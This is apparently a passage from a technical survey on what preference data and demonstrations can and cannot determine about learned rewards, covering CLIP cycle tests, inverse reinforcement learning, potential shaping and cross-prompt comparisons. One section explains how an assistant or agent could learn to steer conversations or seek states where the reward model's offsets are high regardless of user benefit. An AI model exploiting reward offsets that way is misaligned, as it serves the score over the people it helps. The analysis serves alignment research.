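In *Can the Parts Fool the Test?*, Zhou and Xiang (2026) propose the double difference as a general test. They take two real image-caption pairs, swap the captions, and keep the example only if both swapped pairs are wrong. They call this a *counterfactual pairing cycle*. A model passes if the two real pairs have a higher total score than the swapped ones. Zhu and colleagues use the same criterion for Winoground, but Zhou and Xiang also prove that no simpler comparison would suffice.

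A comparison can add up the scores of some image-caption pairs, each multiplied by a weight w that is positive for pairs that should score high and negative for pairs that should score low. By the theorem, such a comparison cancels every score of the form a(x) + b(y), where a depends only on the image x and b only on the caption y, exactly when the weights add to zero over each image's pairs and over each caption's pairs.

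For a score of the form a(x) + b(y), the comparison equals the sum of a(x) times the total weight of each image, plus the sum of b(y) times the total weight of each caption. If all the totals are zero, the comparison is zero. If some image has a nonzero total, let a equal 1 for that image and 0 for all others, and let b equal 0 everywhere. The comparison then equals that image's total, which is nonzero. The same argument applies to captions.

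Picking between two captions for one image doesn't meet this condition, because the weights, 1 and −1, add to zero for the image but not for either caption. A model can therefore succeed by preferring captions that sound natural. With two images and two captions, the only weights that meet the condition are 1 for the real pairs and −1 for the swapped ones, or a multiple of these.

Zhou and Xiang built cycles from COCO, a collection of photos with labeled objects, and tested a CLIP model on them. The model passed at least 99.7 percent of the easiest cycles, in which the swapped captions mentioned the wrong objects. In stricter cycles, both photos contained the objects in the captions, so only the relation between the objects was wrong. For these, Zhou and Xiang also trained a new scoring formula on CLIP's image and caption vectors, without changing the vectors. The table shows the share of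 cycles passed. Chance is 0.5.

| What differs | CLIP's own scores | Trained formula |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, two versions | 0.511 and 0.536 | 0.490 and 0.505 |
| Above or below | 0.527 | 0.659 |
| Relation between the same two objects | 0.495 | 0.599 |
| Relative size | 0.763 | 0.787 |

Offsets can't explain the failure on left and right, because they cancel. For a score computed from an image vector u and a caption vector v as uᵀMv, where M is a matrix of weights, the double difference equals

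(u₁ − u₂)ᵀ M (v₁ − v₂).

If the image vectors don't differ according to which object is on the left, no choice of M can help. Allowing M to combine more directions raised accuracy from 0.784 to 0.959 on cycles that differed in their objects, but accuracy stayed near chance for left and right. Zhou and Xiang tested only this formula, so another kind might still recover the information.

Passing a cycle doesn't prove that a model understands the relation either. The test rules out shortcuts that use only the image or only the caption, but not shortcuts that use both, such as which objects usually appear together.

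The double difference can also serve as a loss, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the total score of the real pairs minus that of the swapped pairs. This loss has the same form as IOPO's comparison between matched and mismatched groups. Zhou and Xiang trained one model with it and another to classify pairs as real or wrong. They made the second model's wrong pairs by adding a telltale sentence to the correct caption. That model learned to separate the marked captions from the real ones almost perfectly, but it passed only 88.2 percent of new, unmarked cycles, compared with 92.7 percent for the model trained on cycles.

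The telltale sentence may not be the main reason for the gap. A third model learned to classify the four pairs in each cycle separately, with no marked captions, and passed 88.5 percent. It had to fit the level of each pair as well as the double difference, so its lower accuracy could be another case of the drawback that Ma and Collins describe. The test also favors the model trained on cycles, because it measures exactly what that model was trained to improve.

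As with IOPO, a loss that depends only on the double difference doesn't ensure the right choice within each context. Training on cycles alone doesn't determine the offset for each caption or each image, so a model could get the cycle comparison right while captioning both the cat photo and the dog photo "dog". To label or search for individual photos, it would also need training on direct choices between captions and between images, as in CLIP.

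## Inverse reinforcement learning and the unknown value of states

In the methods described so far, someone else supplies each context. An agent that acts over many steps partly chooses its own contexts, so an arbitrary offset to the reward in each context can change what the agent ought to do.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses an agent's behavior to infer the reward it was trying to achieve. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its decisions. They note that a reward that reproduces the observed behavior is often not enough, because people also want to predict what the agent would do in other settings.

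Inverse reinforcement learning is usually set in a *Markov decision process*. The context is a state s, and the output is an action a. Each action earns a reward r(s,a) and leads to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and below 1. The agent's policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

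A long record of an agent's behavior shows its policy, and therefore how it ranks the actions available in each state, but does not directly show how much the agent would prefer to be in one state rather than another.

### From choices to rewards

If an agent always takes the best action, its behavior reveals very little about its reward. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behavior. They therefore study *entropy-regularized* agents, which get a bonus for varying their actions. These agents take better actions more often but sometimes take worse ones, so we can infer how much better one action is than another from how often the agent takes each, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

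Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward and bonuses that the agent can expect from there. Let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] be the value of taking action a first, where E is the average over possible next states. If the bonus has a weight of one, then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

V(s) is the logarithm of a partition function. With two actions, the agent chooses the first with probability σ(Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)), so its behavior consists of within-context comparisons with Q as the score. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

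r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The behavior determines the first term but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward that produces the same policy. To see why, suppose v(s) is the value of each state under the new reward. Then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the action probabilities add to one, log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) = v(s), so v satisfies the equation that defines the value. Cao and colleagues show that no other function does. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers and the policy determines only n(k − 1) of them, which leaves one free number per state.

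When γ is 0, the last term disappears and r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s), where the free number v(s) is the prompt offset of a one-step reward model. When γ is positive, raising v for a state raises the reward of every action taken in that state and lowers the reward of every action that can lead to it.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s), the same convention DPO uses for its implicit rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this the *myopic* reward, because every state then has the same value and the agent gains nothing by looking ahead. They prove that searching among such rewards is equivalent to imitating the agent's choices directly. A myopic reward therefore contains no information beyond the policy. Cao and colleagues argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods nevertheless tacitly assume that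 the observed agent is myopic.

### Potential shaping

Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is a function of the state called a potential. Ng, Harada and Russell had studied such changes in 1999 for a different purpose, speeding up learning. An agent in a maze that gets a reward only at the exit may take a long time to learn anything, so a developer might add rewards for getting closer. Carelessly chosen rewards could teach the agent to walk in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

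The reason is that the additions cancel along any path. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. An ordinary offset c(s) instead adds c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …, which depends on the path, so it can change which path the agent prefers.

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues extended the result to agents that are penalized for departing from a reference policy, as language models are in reinforcement learning from human feedback (*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Using Cao and colleagues' theorem, they conclude that potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves such an agent's optimal policy unchanged.

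Cao and colleagues gave their main proofs for finite numbers of states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Behavior again determines the reward only up to potential shaping, apart from changes that affect events of probability zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, changing the combinations of weights that behavior leaves undetermined does not affect the training loss. The squared error in the other combinations shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations therefore improve only the estimate of the identifiable part of the reward.

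### Two explanations for the same trip

Suppose a traveler at a junction can take the left road to town A or the right road to town B. The trip ends in the town, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The traveler goes left 88 percent of the time, so the total value of going left must be 2 higher than that of going right. The traveler might enjoy the left road or might want to be in town A.

| Explanation | Reward for left and right road | Reward for towns A and B | Goes left | Goes left after the roads are swapped |
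|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the road | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Likes the town | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 88% | 12% |

Town A's reward of 4 counts as 2 at the junction, because it arrives one step later. The two explanations differ by potential shaping with Φ = −4 for town A and 0 elsewhere. No number of trips can distinguish them, but this doesn't matter in the original environment, because the left road is the better choice under both.

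Suppose new construction makes the left road lead to town B and the right road to town A. A self-driving car that learned the first explanation would take the left road, while one that learned the second would take the right. If the traveler wants to be in town A, the first car takes them to the wrong town.

Shaping fails here because the adjustment to the left road's reward offsets the reward for town A only while that road leads to town A. The learned reward is assigned to the road, so it stays the same when the road's destination changes.

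These are only two of many possible explanations. If town A has a reward of u, the left road must have a reward of 2 − u/2. After the swap, the left road is better by 2 − u, which can be any number. The traveler's original behavior therefore does not determine which road they would take after the swap.

### When an answer determines the next prompt

The problem can arise without any change in the environment when the reward model is trained on single replies. Suppose a user tells an assistant that a program has crashed. The assistant can suggest a fix at once, which scores 1, or ask for the error message, which scores 0. Either way, its best reply in the next turn scores 2. Without discounting, the total is 3 for suggesting a fix and 2 for asking.

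Adding 5 to the score of every reply in conversations where the user has supplied the error message changes no comparison between two replies to the same conversation, but it raises the total for asking to 7. Subtracting 5 instead would strongly discourage the assistant from asking. An assistant trained on the sum of its scores would learn to steer conversations towards contexts with high offsets, whether or not these help the user. Similarly, an agent that edits files or browses websites could seek out states where the reward model happens to give every action a high score.

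The offset has this effect because a one-step reward model corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 0, while later turns also count in a conversation. Demonstrations from a far-sighted agent leave only potential shaping undetermined, so any bonus for reaching a state is matched by a deduction on the way there. Comparisons of single replies leave an offset with no such deduction. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows more generally that when a reward is learned with one discount factor and used with another, optimizing the learned reward is not guaranteed to produce the right actions if the data leave potential shaping undetermined.

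GRPO would subtract the average total of several conversations that start with the same prompt, but this does not solve the problem. The conversations may pass through different contexts, so their offsets don't cancel. If raters compare whole conversations from the same starting prompt and the reward model gives each one a single score, the only free offset belongs to that prompt and is harmless again.

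### A second environment or discount factor

In the travel example, watching the traveler after the swap would show whether they like the road or the town. If they go right 88 percent of the time, then 2 − u = −2, so u = 4 and they like the town. Watching someone with the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.25 would also show this. That person would still go left 88 percent of the time if they like the road, but only 73 percent of the time if they like the town, because the town's reward would count for less.

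Cao and colleagues generalize this idea to two agents, or *experts*, that share a reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula for the reward applies to each expert, and subtracting one version from the other removes the unknown reward:

log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s) = (γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₁(s)) − (γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] − V₂(s)).

The subscripts refer to the two experts. The left side comes from their behavior, and the right side contains 2n unknown values, two for each state. There is one such equation for every state and action. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to one constant. The constant cannot be determined because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change either expert's behavior.

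In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a computable test for whether two experts' settings differ enough to identify the reward. They arrange the coefficients of the unknown values in a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent equations. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. They generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 for every pair. The condition also held on a grid of 100 cells when a random move replaced the chosen one 40 percent of the time for one expert and 20 percent for the other, and when only the discount factor differed.

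Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore provide a safety margin that grows with the size of the errors and the number of actions.

Some rewards remain undetermined no matter how many experts researchers observe. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an *exogenous* variable, which changes in a way that doesn't depend on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. For a farmer, the weather is such a variable. An extra reward of 10 on every sunny day wouldn't change any of the farmer's decisions, because the farmer can't influence the sun. The same is true in every environment where the weather is outside the farmer's control.

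Prompts that a developer chooses are exogenous in this sense, because the model's answer to one does not affect the next. Observing more such settings therefore cannot determine the prompt offset, but the offset is harmless as long as the model cannot influence its prompts. In a conversation, the next prompt depends on the model's answer, so the context is no longer exogenous.

### Predicting behavior without knowing the full reward

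Researchers may still be able to predict what an expert would do in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed experts' behavior gives the right policy there if and only if watching another expert in that environment would add no information about the reward.

After watching the traveler before and after the swap, for example, researchers would know the difference in reward between the two roads and between the two towns. They could not tell whether the traveler gets an extra reward for being on any road or in any town. But as long as every trip includes one road and one town, these extra rewards add the same amount to each option, so researchers could still predict the traveler's choices for any other pattern of destinations.

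Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent, with the wind's direction as an exogenous variable. The reward was never identifiable, but observing four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to train an optimal agent for any other pattern. They also studied a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but observing the company at two levels of randomness in productivity, 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict its behavior at 0.6.

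### Assumptions that make one expert enough

Restricting the form of the reward can remove the need for the second expert. If the traveler's reward depends only on where they are, the roads can't have different rewards, so town A must be worth 4 more than town B. Choosing between actions then means comparing the states they can lead to.

Two states are linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that, in environments without randomness, a reward that depends only on the state is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links join all the states. This resembles the condition that a comparison graph must be connected. Towns A and B are linked because the agent can reach either one from the junction, but the junction is not linked to either town. Adding 1 to the junction's reward and subtracting 2 from both towns' rewards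 therefore changes no decision.

In the travel example, the assumption selects one explanation, but the data can't test the assumption because a suitable pair of town rewards can match any frequency of going left. With more actions, the data can contradict the assumption, since there are n(k − 1) equations for only n unknown values and possibly no reward of this form fits the behavior.

A more flexible option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the company, Rolland and colleagues used sales, existing capital and new investment. Behavior at two levels of randomness then determined the reward exactly, even though productivity is exogenous. This included the constant, because no weighted sum of these three features is the same in every situation. As in Li and Xu's example with two features, the assumption adds information that the choices don't contain.

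A known deadline can also help. Even if the reward for each action stays the same over time, the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches because it has less future to consider. At the last step, its choices depend only on the immediate reward and any known final reward. Comparing these choices with earlier ones helps separate immediate rewards from the value of later states. Cao and colleagues show that this identifies the reward up to a constant in some environments without randomness. For example, it works when the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, and the task lasts at least d + 1 steps. However, researchers need to observe many complete runs instead of a single long one.

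### Whether the experts share a reward

The results for two experts assume that both have the same reward, and the equations provide a partial test of this assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that, when the environments differ enough, at most one reward fits both experts, up to a constant. If none does, the experts may have different rewards, but the assumed transition probabilities or discount factors could also be wrong.

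The test cannot detect every disagreement. Suppose the traveler before the swap simply likes the left road, a different traveler after the swap likes the right road, and each takes their favorite 88 percent of the time. Two people who both want to reach town A would choose the roads with the same frequencies, so researchers would infer a shared reward that neither traveler has. They could discover the mistake by watching the first traveler where both roads lead to each town equally often. Someone who cared only about the towns would go left half the time, but this traveler would still go left 88 percent of the time.

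With n states and k actions, a disagreement between two rewards can involve up to nk independent numbers, one for each state-action pair. When the rank condition holds, the test misses disagreements along 2n − 1 independent directions because they are compatible with a shared reward. In environments like the random ones that Rolland and colleagues generated, with 18 states and 5 actions, that is 35 of 90 directions. With only two actions, it would be 35 of 36, leaving one direction in which the test could detect a disagreement.

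Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while the environment changes, instead of watching two different experts. This makes it more plausible that the reward stays the same, but it requires the expert to notice the change and adapt.

If the reward depends on the next state as well as on the current state and action, an action's average reward changes with the transition probabilities. Two experts with the same reward function can therefore appear to have different rewards for the same action if they face different transition probabilities.

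### Demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories

People can also compare *trajectories*, which are whole sequences of states and actions, or shorter fragments of them. Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of each kind would determine about rewards that may depend on the next state. The noise in the table's comparisons follows the Bradley–Terry model.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
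|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an agent that always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by an entropy-regularized agent | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible next states |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach |
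| Comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

Comparisons of whole trajectories leave potential shaping undetermined because it changes each trajectory's total reward by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. If raters compare trajectories from different starting states, the shaping remains undetermined only if Φ is the same at all of those states. If they compare only trajectories with the same start, each starting state has its own arbitrary constant, as each prompt does.

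Fragments are more informative because raters can judge part of a trajectory without the rest. In the travel example, the complete left trip scores 2 higher under both explanations. But if raters compare only the two roads, the left one scores 2 higher if the traveler likes the road and the same as the right one if the traveler likes the town. This comparison separates the two explanations only if raters ignore where each road leads. Someone who credited the left road for ending at town A would choose it 88 percent of the time under either explanation. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, which determine even the overall constant, but few real datasets would include these.

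All four kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the original environment. Skalse and Abate show that demonstrations by an entropy-regularized agent are also enough to rank every possible policy in that environment. Demonstrations by an agent that always acts optimally are generally not enough for this, because they don't show how bad the other actions are.

Even noiseless comparisons between trajectories can fail to determine an optimal policy. Suppose one road leads to a good town or a bad one with equal probability, and another always leads to a town ranked between them. The order of the three towns doesn't determine which road is better, because that depends on how much better one town is than another. Asking people to choose between gambles over trajectories would provide this information.

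### Moving a learned reward to a new environment

The second row of the table includes a freedom that the travel example didn't. If an action leads to town A or town B equally often, the agent's behavior depends only on the average of the two rewards. Rewards of 0 for both towns therefore fit the behavior as well as 1,000 for A and −1,000 for B. If the probability of reaching A rises from 50 to 51 percent, the average stays at 0 in the first case but becomes 20 in the second.

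Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For every state and action whose transition probabilities change, one can choose any average reward for the new environment and find a reward function that produces it and still fits the original behavior. Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. If the transition probabilities change even slightly in only one state, rewards that fit the same demonstrations can be at distance 1 in the new environment.

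These are worst cases. A learning algorithm that favors small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose 1,000 and −1,000, but that preference comes from the algorithm, not the demonstrations. Assuming that rewards don't depend on the next state removes this freedom, although potential shaping can still cause errors, as it did for the traveler.

Comparisons of whole trajectories are more useful here, because raters see which outcome occurred. If a road sometimes leads to each town, they can judge the two outcomes separately. The only remaining ambiguity in the reward for steps that can occur is then potential shaping, which doesn't affect which policy is optimal, even if the probabilities change, by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. The learned reward should therefore work in a new environment with the same discount factor, as long as no new kinds of steps become possible. The swapped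 roads don't meet this condition, because nobody had ever taken the left road to town B.

### When the model of behavior is wrong

All these results depend on an assumption about how rewards produce behavior. Skalse and Abate note that people tend to discount the future differently than the standard models assume and are often sensitive to risk, which most methods ignore. They derive conditions for how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They also cite experiments from 2021 in which inaccurate models of human behavior caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

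A second environment doesn't prevent this kind of error. Suppose the traveler wants to reach town A but doesn't know that the roads have been swapped, and still goes left 88 percent of the time. A researcher who assumes that the traveler knows where the roads lead would calculate 2 − u = 2, get u = 0, and conclude that the traveler likes the left road and doesn't care about the towns. With only the original observations, the researcher would have known that both explanations were possible.

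Learning the model of behavior from the same data as the reward is also difficult. Skalse and Abate describe how Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that when an algorithm learns both together and favors the simplest combination, there are always degenerate solutions that fit the data but don't separate what someone wants from how they make decisions.

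## Ratings, comparisons across prompts and a fixed reference option

Watching an agent in a second environment gives only indirect evidence about the value of its states. Developers of language models can ask people more directly how answers to different prompts compare. The table shows five kinds of feedback, using the questions about prime numbers as examples.

| Feedback | What a rater might be asked | What unlimited data leave undetermined |
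|---|---|---|
| Comparison across prompts | Does "Yes" answer "Is 7 prime?" better than "No" answers "Is 8 prime?"? | One constant for all prompts, if the comparisons connect them |
| Rating | How good is "Yes" as an answer to "Is 7 prime?"? | Nothing about the rated answers, if the scale means the same for every prompt |
| Price | How much would you pay to replace "No" with "Yes" as the answer to "Is 7 prime?"? | One constant per prompt |
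| Ranking by strength | Do you prefer "Yes" for 7 more strongly than "No" for 8? | One constant per prompt, and possibly the exact size of each difference |
| Option to reject | Is "Yes" or "No" the better answer to "Is 7 prime?", or is neither acceptable? | How high the standard of acceptance is for each prompt |

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected comparisons across prompts for two datasets, one of Reddit post summaries and one of requests for help. They paired one response to each prompt with a response to another prompt. Raters chose the response that answered its own prompt better, or called the two equal. ChatGPT supplied the training labels, and crowd workers made 2,000 comparisons, some within prompts and some across them.

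In one example, raters had rejected two responses, each in a comparison with another response to the same prompt. One suggested a bath for a dog that kept scratching, and the other declined to give a chili recipe. Those comparisons showed only that each response had lost. When the two were compared with each other, the advice about the dog won because it at least answered the question.

Annotators could usually make such judgments. When both responses had won their ordinary comparisons, or both had lost, annotators preferred one of them 71 percent of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, they preferred the earlier loser in 19 percent of cases and judged the two equally good in 28 percent. Bansal and colleagues conclude that what people prefer depends on the context of the comparison. But the same pattern would appear if every answer had one fixed reward. If one prompt's answers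 have rewards of 2 and 1 and another's have 0 and −1, the loser under the first prompt is better than the winner under the second.

### How reliable these comparisons are

Sun and colleagues argue that comparisons across prompts should produce more accurate labels than comparisons of answers to the same prompt. Two answers that a language model gives to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters easily pick the wrong one. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because the average quality of answers also varies between prompts.

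Suppose the quality of answers to each prompt has a variance of 1, and the prompts' average quality also has a variance of 1. The difference in quality between two answers then has a variance of 2 if they answer the same prompt and 4 if they answer different prompts. If quality is normally distributed and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the better answer about 73 percent of the time when the prompt is the same and 78 percent when the prompts differ.

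Sun and colleagues prove that, for many other distributions, random comparisons across prompts are on average at least as accurate as random comparisons within a prompt. They assume that the quality of answers follows a symmetric distribution with one peak, and that this distribution has the same shape for every prompt, although its center and width can vary. They also assume that a rater's chance of being right rises with the difference in quality, but more slowly as the difference grows.

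The most questionable assumption is that this chance depends on nothing else. For it to hold, raters must be as good at noticing a given difference between summaries of different posts as between summaries of the same post. The agreement rates that Bansal and colleagues measured give some reason to doubt this.

| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement between two people | Agreement between people and ChatGPT |
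|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Same prompt | 69% | 63% |
| Summaries | Different prompts | 62% | 60% |
| Requests for help | Same prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
| Requests for help | Different prompts | 68.8% | 71% |

Agreement between people judging summaries was 7 points lower for comparisons across prompts than for comparisons within a prompt. Differences in quality were larger across prompts, so agreement should have been higher there if the two kinds of comparison were equally easy for a given difference. For requests for help, the drops in agreement are small enough to be chance. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two raters can share a bias.

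Some pairs of prompts may be especially hard to compare, such as Bansal and colleagues' example of a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbor's wifi. A good answer to the first is helpful, while a good answer to the second may be a refusal, so raters' choices could reflect how they feel about the requests. Bansal and colleagues suggest comparing only similar prompts. But if raters compared harmful requests only with each other, those requests would form a separate part of the comparison graph, with its own free constant.

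Sun and colleagues tested comparisons across prompts on two datasets with answers from six language models. An existing reward model served as the rater and labeled 40,000 pairs, making fewer errors when its scores for the two answers were further apart. New reward models trained on these labels then selected from 500 answers to each test prompt, and those trained on comparisons across prompts selected better answers than those trained on comparisons within prompts. The advantage was greatest when the two answers to each training prompt had similar scores, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs resembled the pairs with similar scores, so the paired answers in ordinary preference data may often be too close in score as well.

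The simulation can't show whether people would do as well, because it assumes that a given difference is as easy to notice across prompts as within one. It also measures only how well the new models choose between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't test whether they learned the right level for each prompt.

### The two partition functions in JPO

Bansal and colleagues use their comparisons to train a language model directly, with a method called Joint Preference Optimization (JPO). If raters prefer response y⁺ to prompt x⁺ over response y⁻ to prompt x⁻, the loss is

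−log σ(β log [π(x⁺,y⁺)/π_ref(x⁺,y⁺)] − β log [π(x⁻,y⁻)/π_ref(x⁻,y⁻)]).

The loss resembles DPO's, but π(x,y) is the probability that the model produces the prompt and then the response. When the prompts are the same, their probabilities cancel and the loss reduces to DPO's.

When the prompts differ, DPO's derivation requires the additional term β log Z(x⁺) − β log Z(x⁻), as it does for comparisons between images. JPO's loss has no explicit partition functions. But since π(x,y) = π(x)π(y|x), it does contain

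β log [π(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺)] − β log [π(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻)].

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a correction for the probability of the prompts. It can do exactly what the partition functions should do. To see why, treat the prompt and response as one long output that the model is free to choose. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is then

π*(x,y) = π_ref(x,y) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z,

with a single constant Z for all prompts. Summing over the responses to one prompt gives π*(x) = π_ref(x) Z(x)/Z. The ratio π*(x)/π_ref(x) is therefore proportional to Z(x), and the constant Z cancels when the loss subtracts one prompt's term from the other's.

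Of the two prompts, the first has rewards of 2 and 1 and the second has rewards of 0 and −1. If the reference model considers the prompts equally likely and β = 1, the optimal model gives the first a probability of 88 percent and the second 12 percent. The log ratios of these probabilities to the original 50 percent are 0.57 and −1.43. They differ by 2, which is the difference in level that DPO's implicit rewards lose.

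So JPO's loss accounts for both partition functions, as long as training also changes the probabilities of prompts. A loss computed from the responses' probabilities alone would leave out the partition functions, as mDPO's does.

The drawback of this solution is that the levels go into the probabilities of prompts, which don't matter when the model only answers prompts. At the optimum, the probability of each response given its prompt is the same as in DPO. A model could satisfy a comparison across prompts by making one prompt more likely, without changing any answer.

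Training on the comparisons improved answers in practice. Bansal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and had ChatGPT compare its responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table also includes KTO, a method that learns from responses individually labeled good or bad.

| Training | Wins on summaries (%) | Wins on requests for help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 43.8 | 57.4 |
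| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

JPO learned from comparisons both within and across prompts, so it had about twice as much data as DPO. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of comparisons, with half of JPO's across prompts, JPO still won 71.9 percent of the time on summaries. When trained only on comparisons across prompts, it won 71.7 percent of the time. Those data contained one response per prompt, so a model could have fit them by changing only the probabilities of prompts. The improvement shows that the network's shared parameters also carried information about what makes a good summary.

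JPO also scored 1.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but this result used no new judgments across prompts. The researchers took a response that had won under one prompt and labeled it better than a response that had lost under another. Their own data suggest that annotators would agree with only about half of these labels.

### Satisfaction labels from conversations

Ratings can also place answers to different prompts on one scale, as each prompt's average rating did in the HelpSteer experiments. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, inferred ratings from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with language models, without asking anyone to rate responses. A language model sorted the user's next message after each response into one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82 percent showed no clear opinion,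 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. The researchers counted follow-up questions that showed engagement as mildly positive and left out responses whose reception remained unclear, which produced 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

The reward model predicts the probability that a label ℓ exceeds each of the three boundaries between levels. Write Pₖ for the predicted probability that ℓ is above k. The loss is

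−Σₖ [1(ℓ > k) log Pₖ + 1(ℓ ≤ k) log(1 − Pₖ)], for k = 1, 2, 3,

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The final score is 1 + P₁ + P₂ + P₃, the average label that the model expects. This loss uses the order of the levels but doesn't assume equal steps between them.

Enough labels for the same answer would identify these probabilities and so fix the level of the score. But each conversation contains only one response to its latest message, so a score that depended only on the user's request could fit every label. For example, it could predict complaints about difficult programming questions whatever the answer. This is the reverse of the overlap gap, in which a score that depends only on the response fits the data.

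The trained model did learn to distinguish answers to the same prompt. With 8 billion parameters, it was 69.7 percent accurate on the hard part of RM-Bench, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight other reward models. On RewardBench it scored 86.0 percent, lower than most of the others, the best of which scored 95.1 percent.

To test the levels, Peng and colleagues measured how often a response that one user reacted well to scored higher than a response that a different user reacted badly to. Their model clearly outperformed reward models trained on preference pairs. However, the 948 test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, and the other reward models had never been trained to predict users' next messages. A reward model could also do well by recognizing the kinds of requests that usually lead to complaints.

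User satisfaction isn't the same as quality either, because users sometimes complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. The researchers corrected 572 such labels, only about 0.3 percent of the data. Without these corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on requests it should refuse fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. So a small systematic error in what a rating means can greatly distort a reward model's behavior on one type of prompt.

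### Improvements to one prompt against another

Even a developer who never compares answers across prompts may have to decide which prompts matter more. Suppose one language model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and another slightly improves the style of two other answers. The second model gives the better answer on two of the three prompts, but most people would prefer the first model.

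Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training algorithm that receives only rankings of answers to the same prompt can always select the developer's preferred language model from those available.

The proof needs two models and two prompts, where each model gives the better answer to one of the prompts. Suppose two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so their rankings are identical, but disagree on which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Any algorithm that uses only the rankings must select the same model for both developers, and one of them will get the model they don't prefer.

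This argument matters only if a model can't give the best answer to every prompt, and in practice training does involve trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO, the loss ended higher than it started on 27 of their 100 test examples, even though the average loss fell.

A developer still needs to know how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. The context offset isn't needed, because it can't affect the choice between models that answer the same prompts.

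Even a complete, error-free ranking of answers across prompts might not be enough to determine which of two models earns more total reward. Suppose the answers to one prompt have rewards of 10 and 5, and those to another have rewards of 9 and 0. Model A gives the better answer to the first prompt and the worse answer to the second, so it earns 10 in total. Model B gives the other two answers and earns 14. If the rewards were instead 10 and 1 for the first prompt and 2 and 0 for the second, all four answers would rank in the same order, but model A would earn 10 and model B would earn 3.

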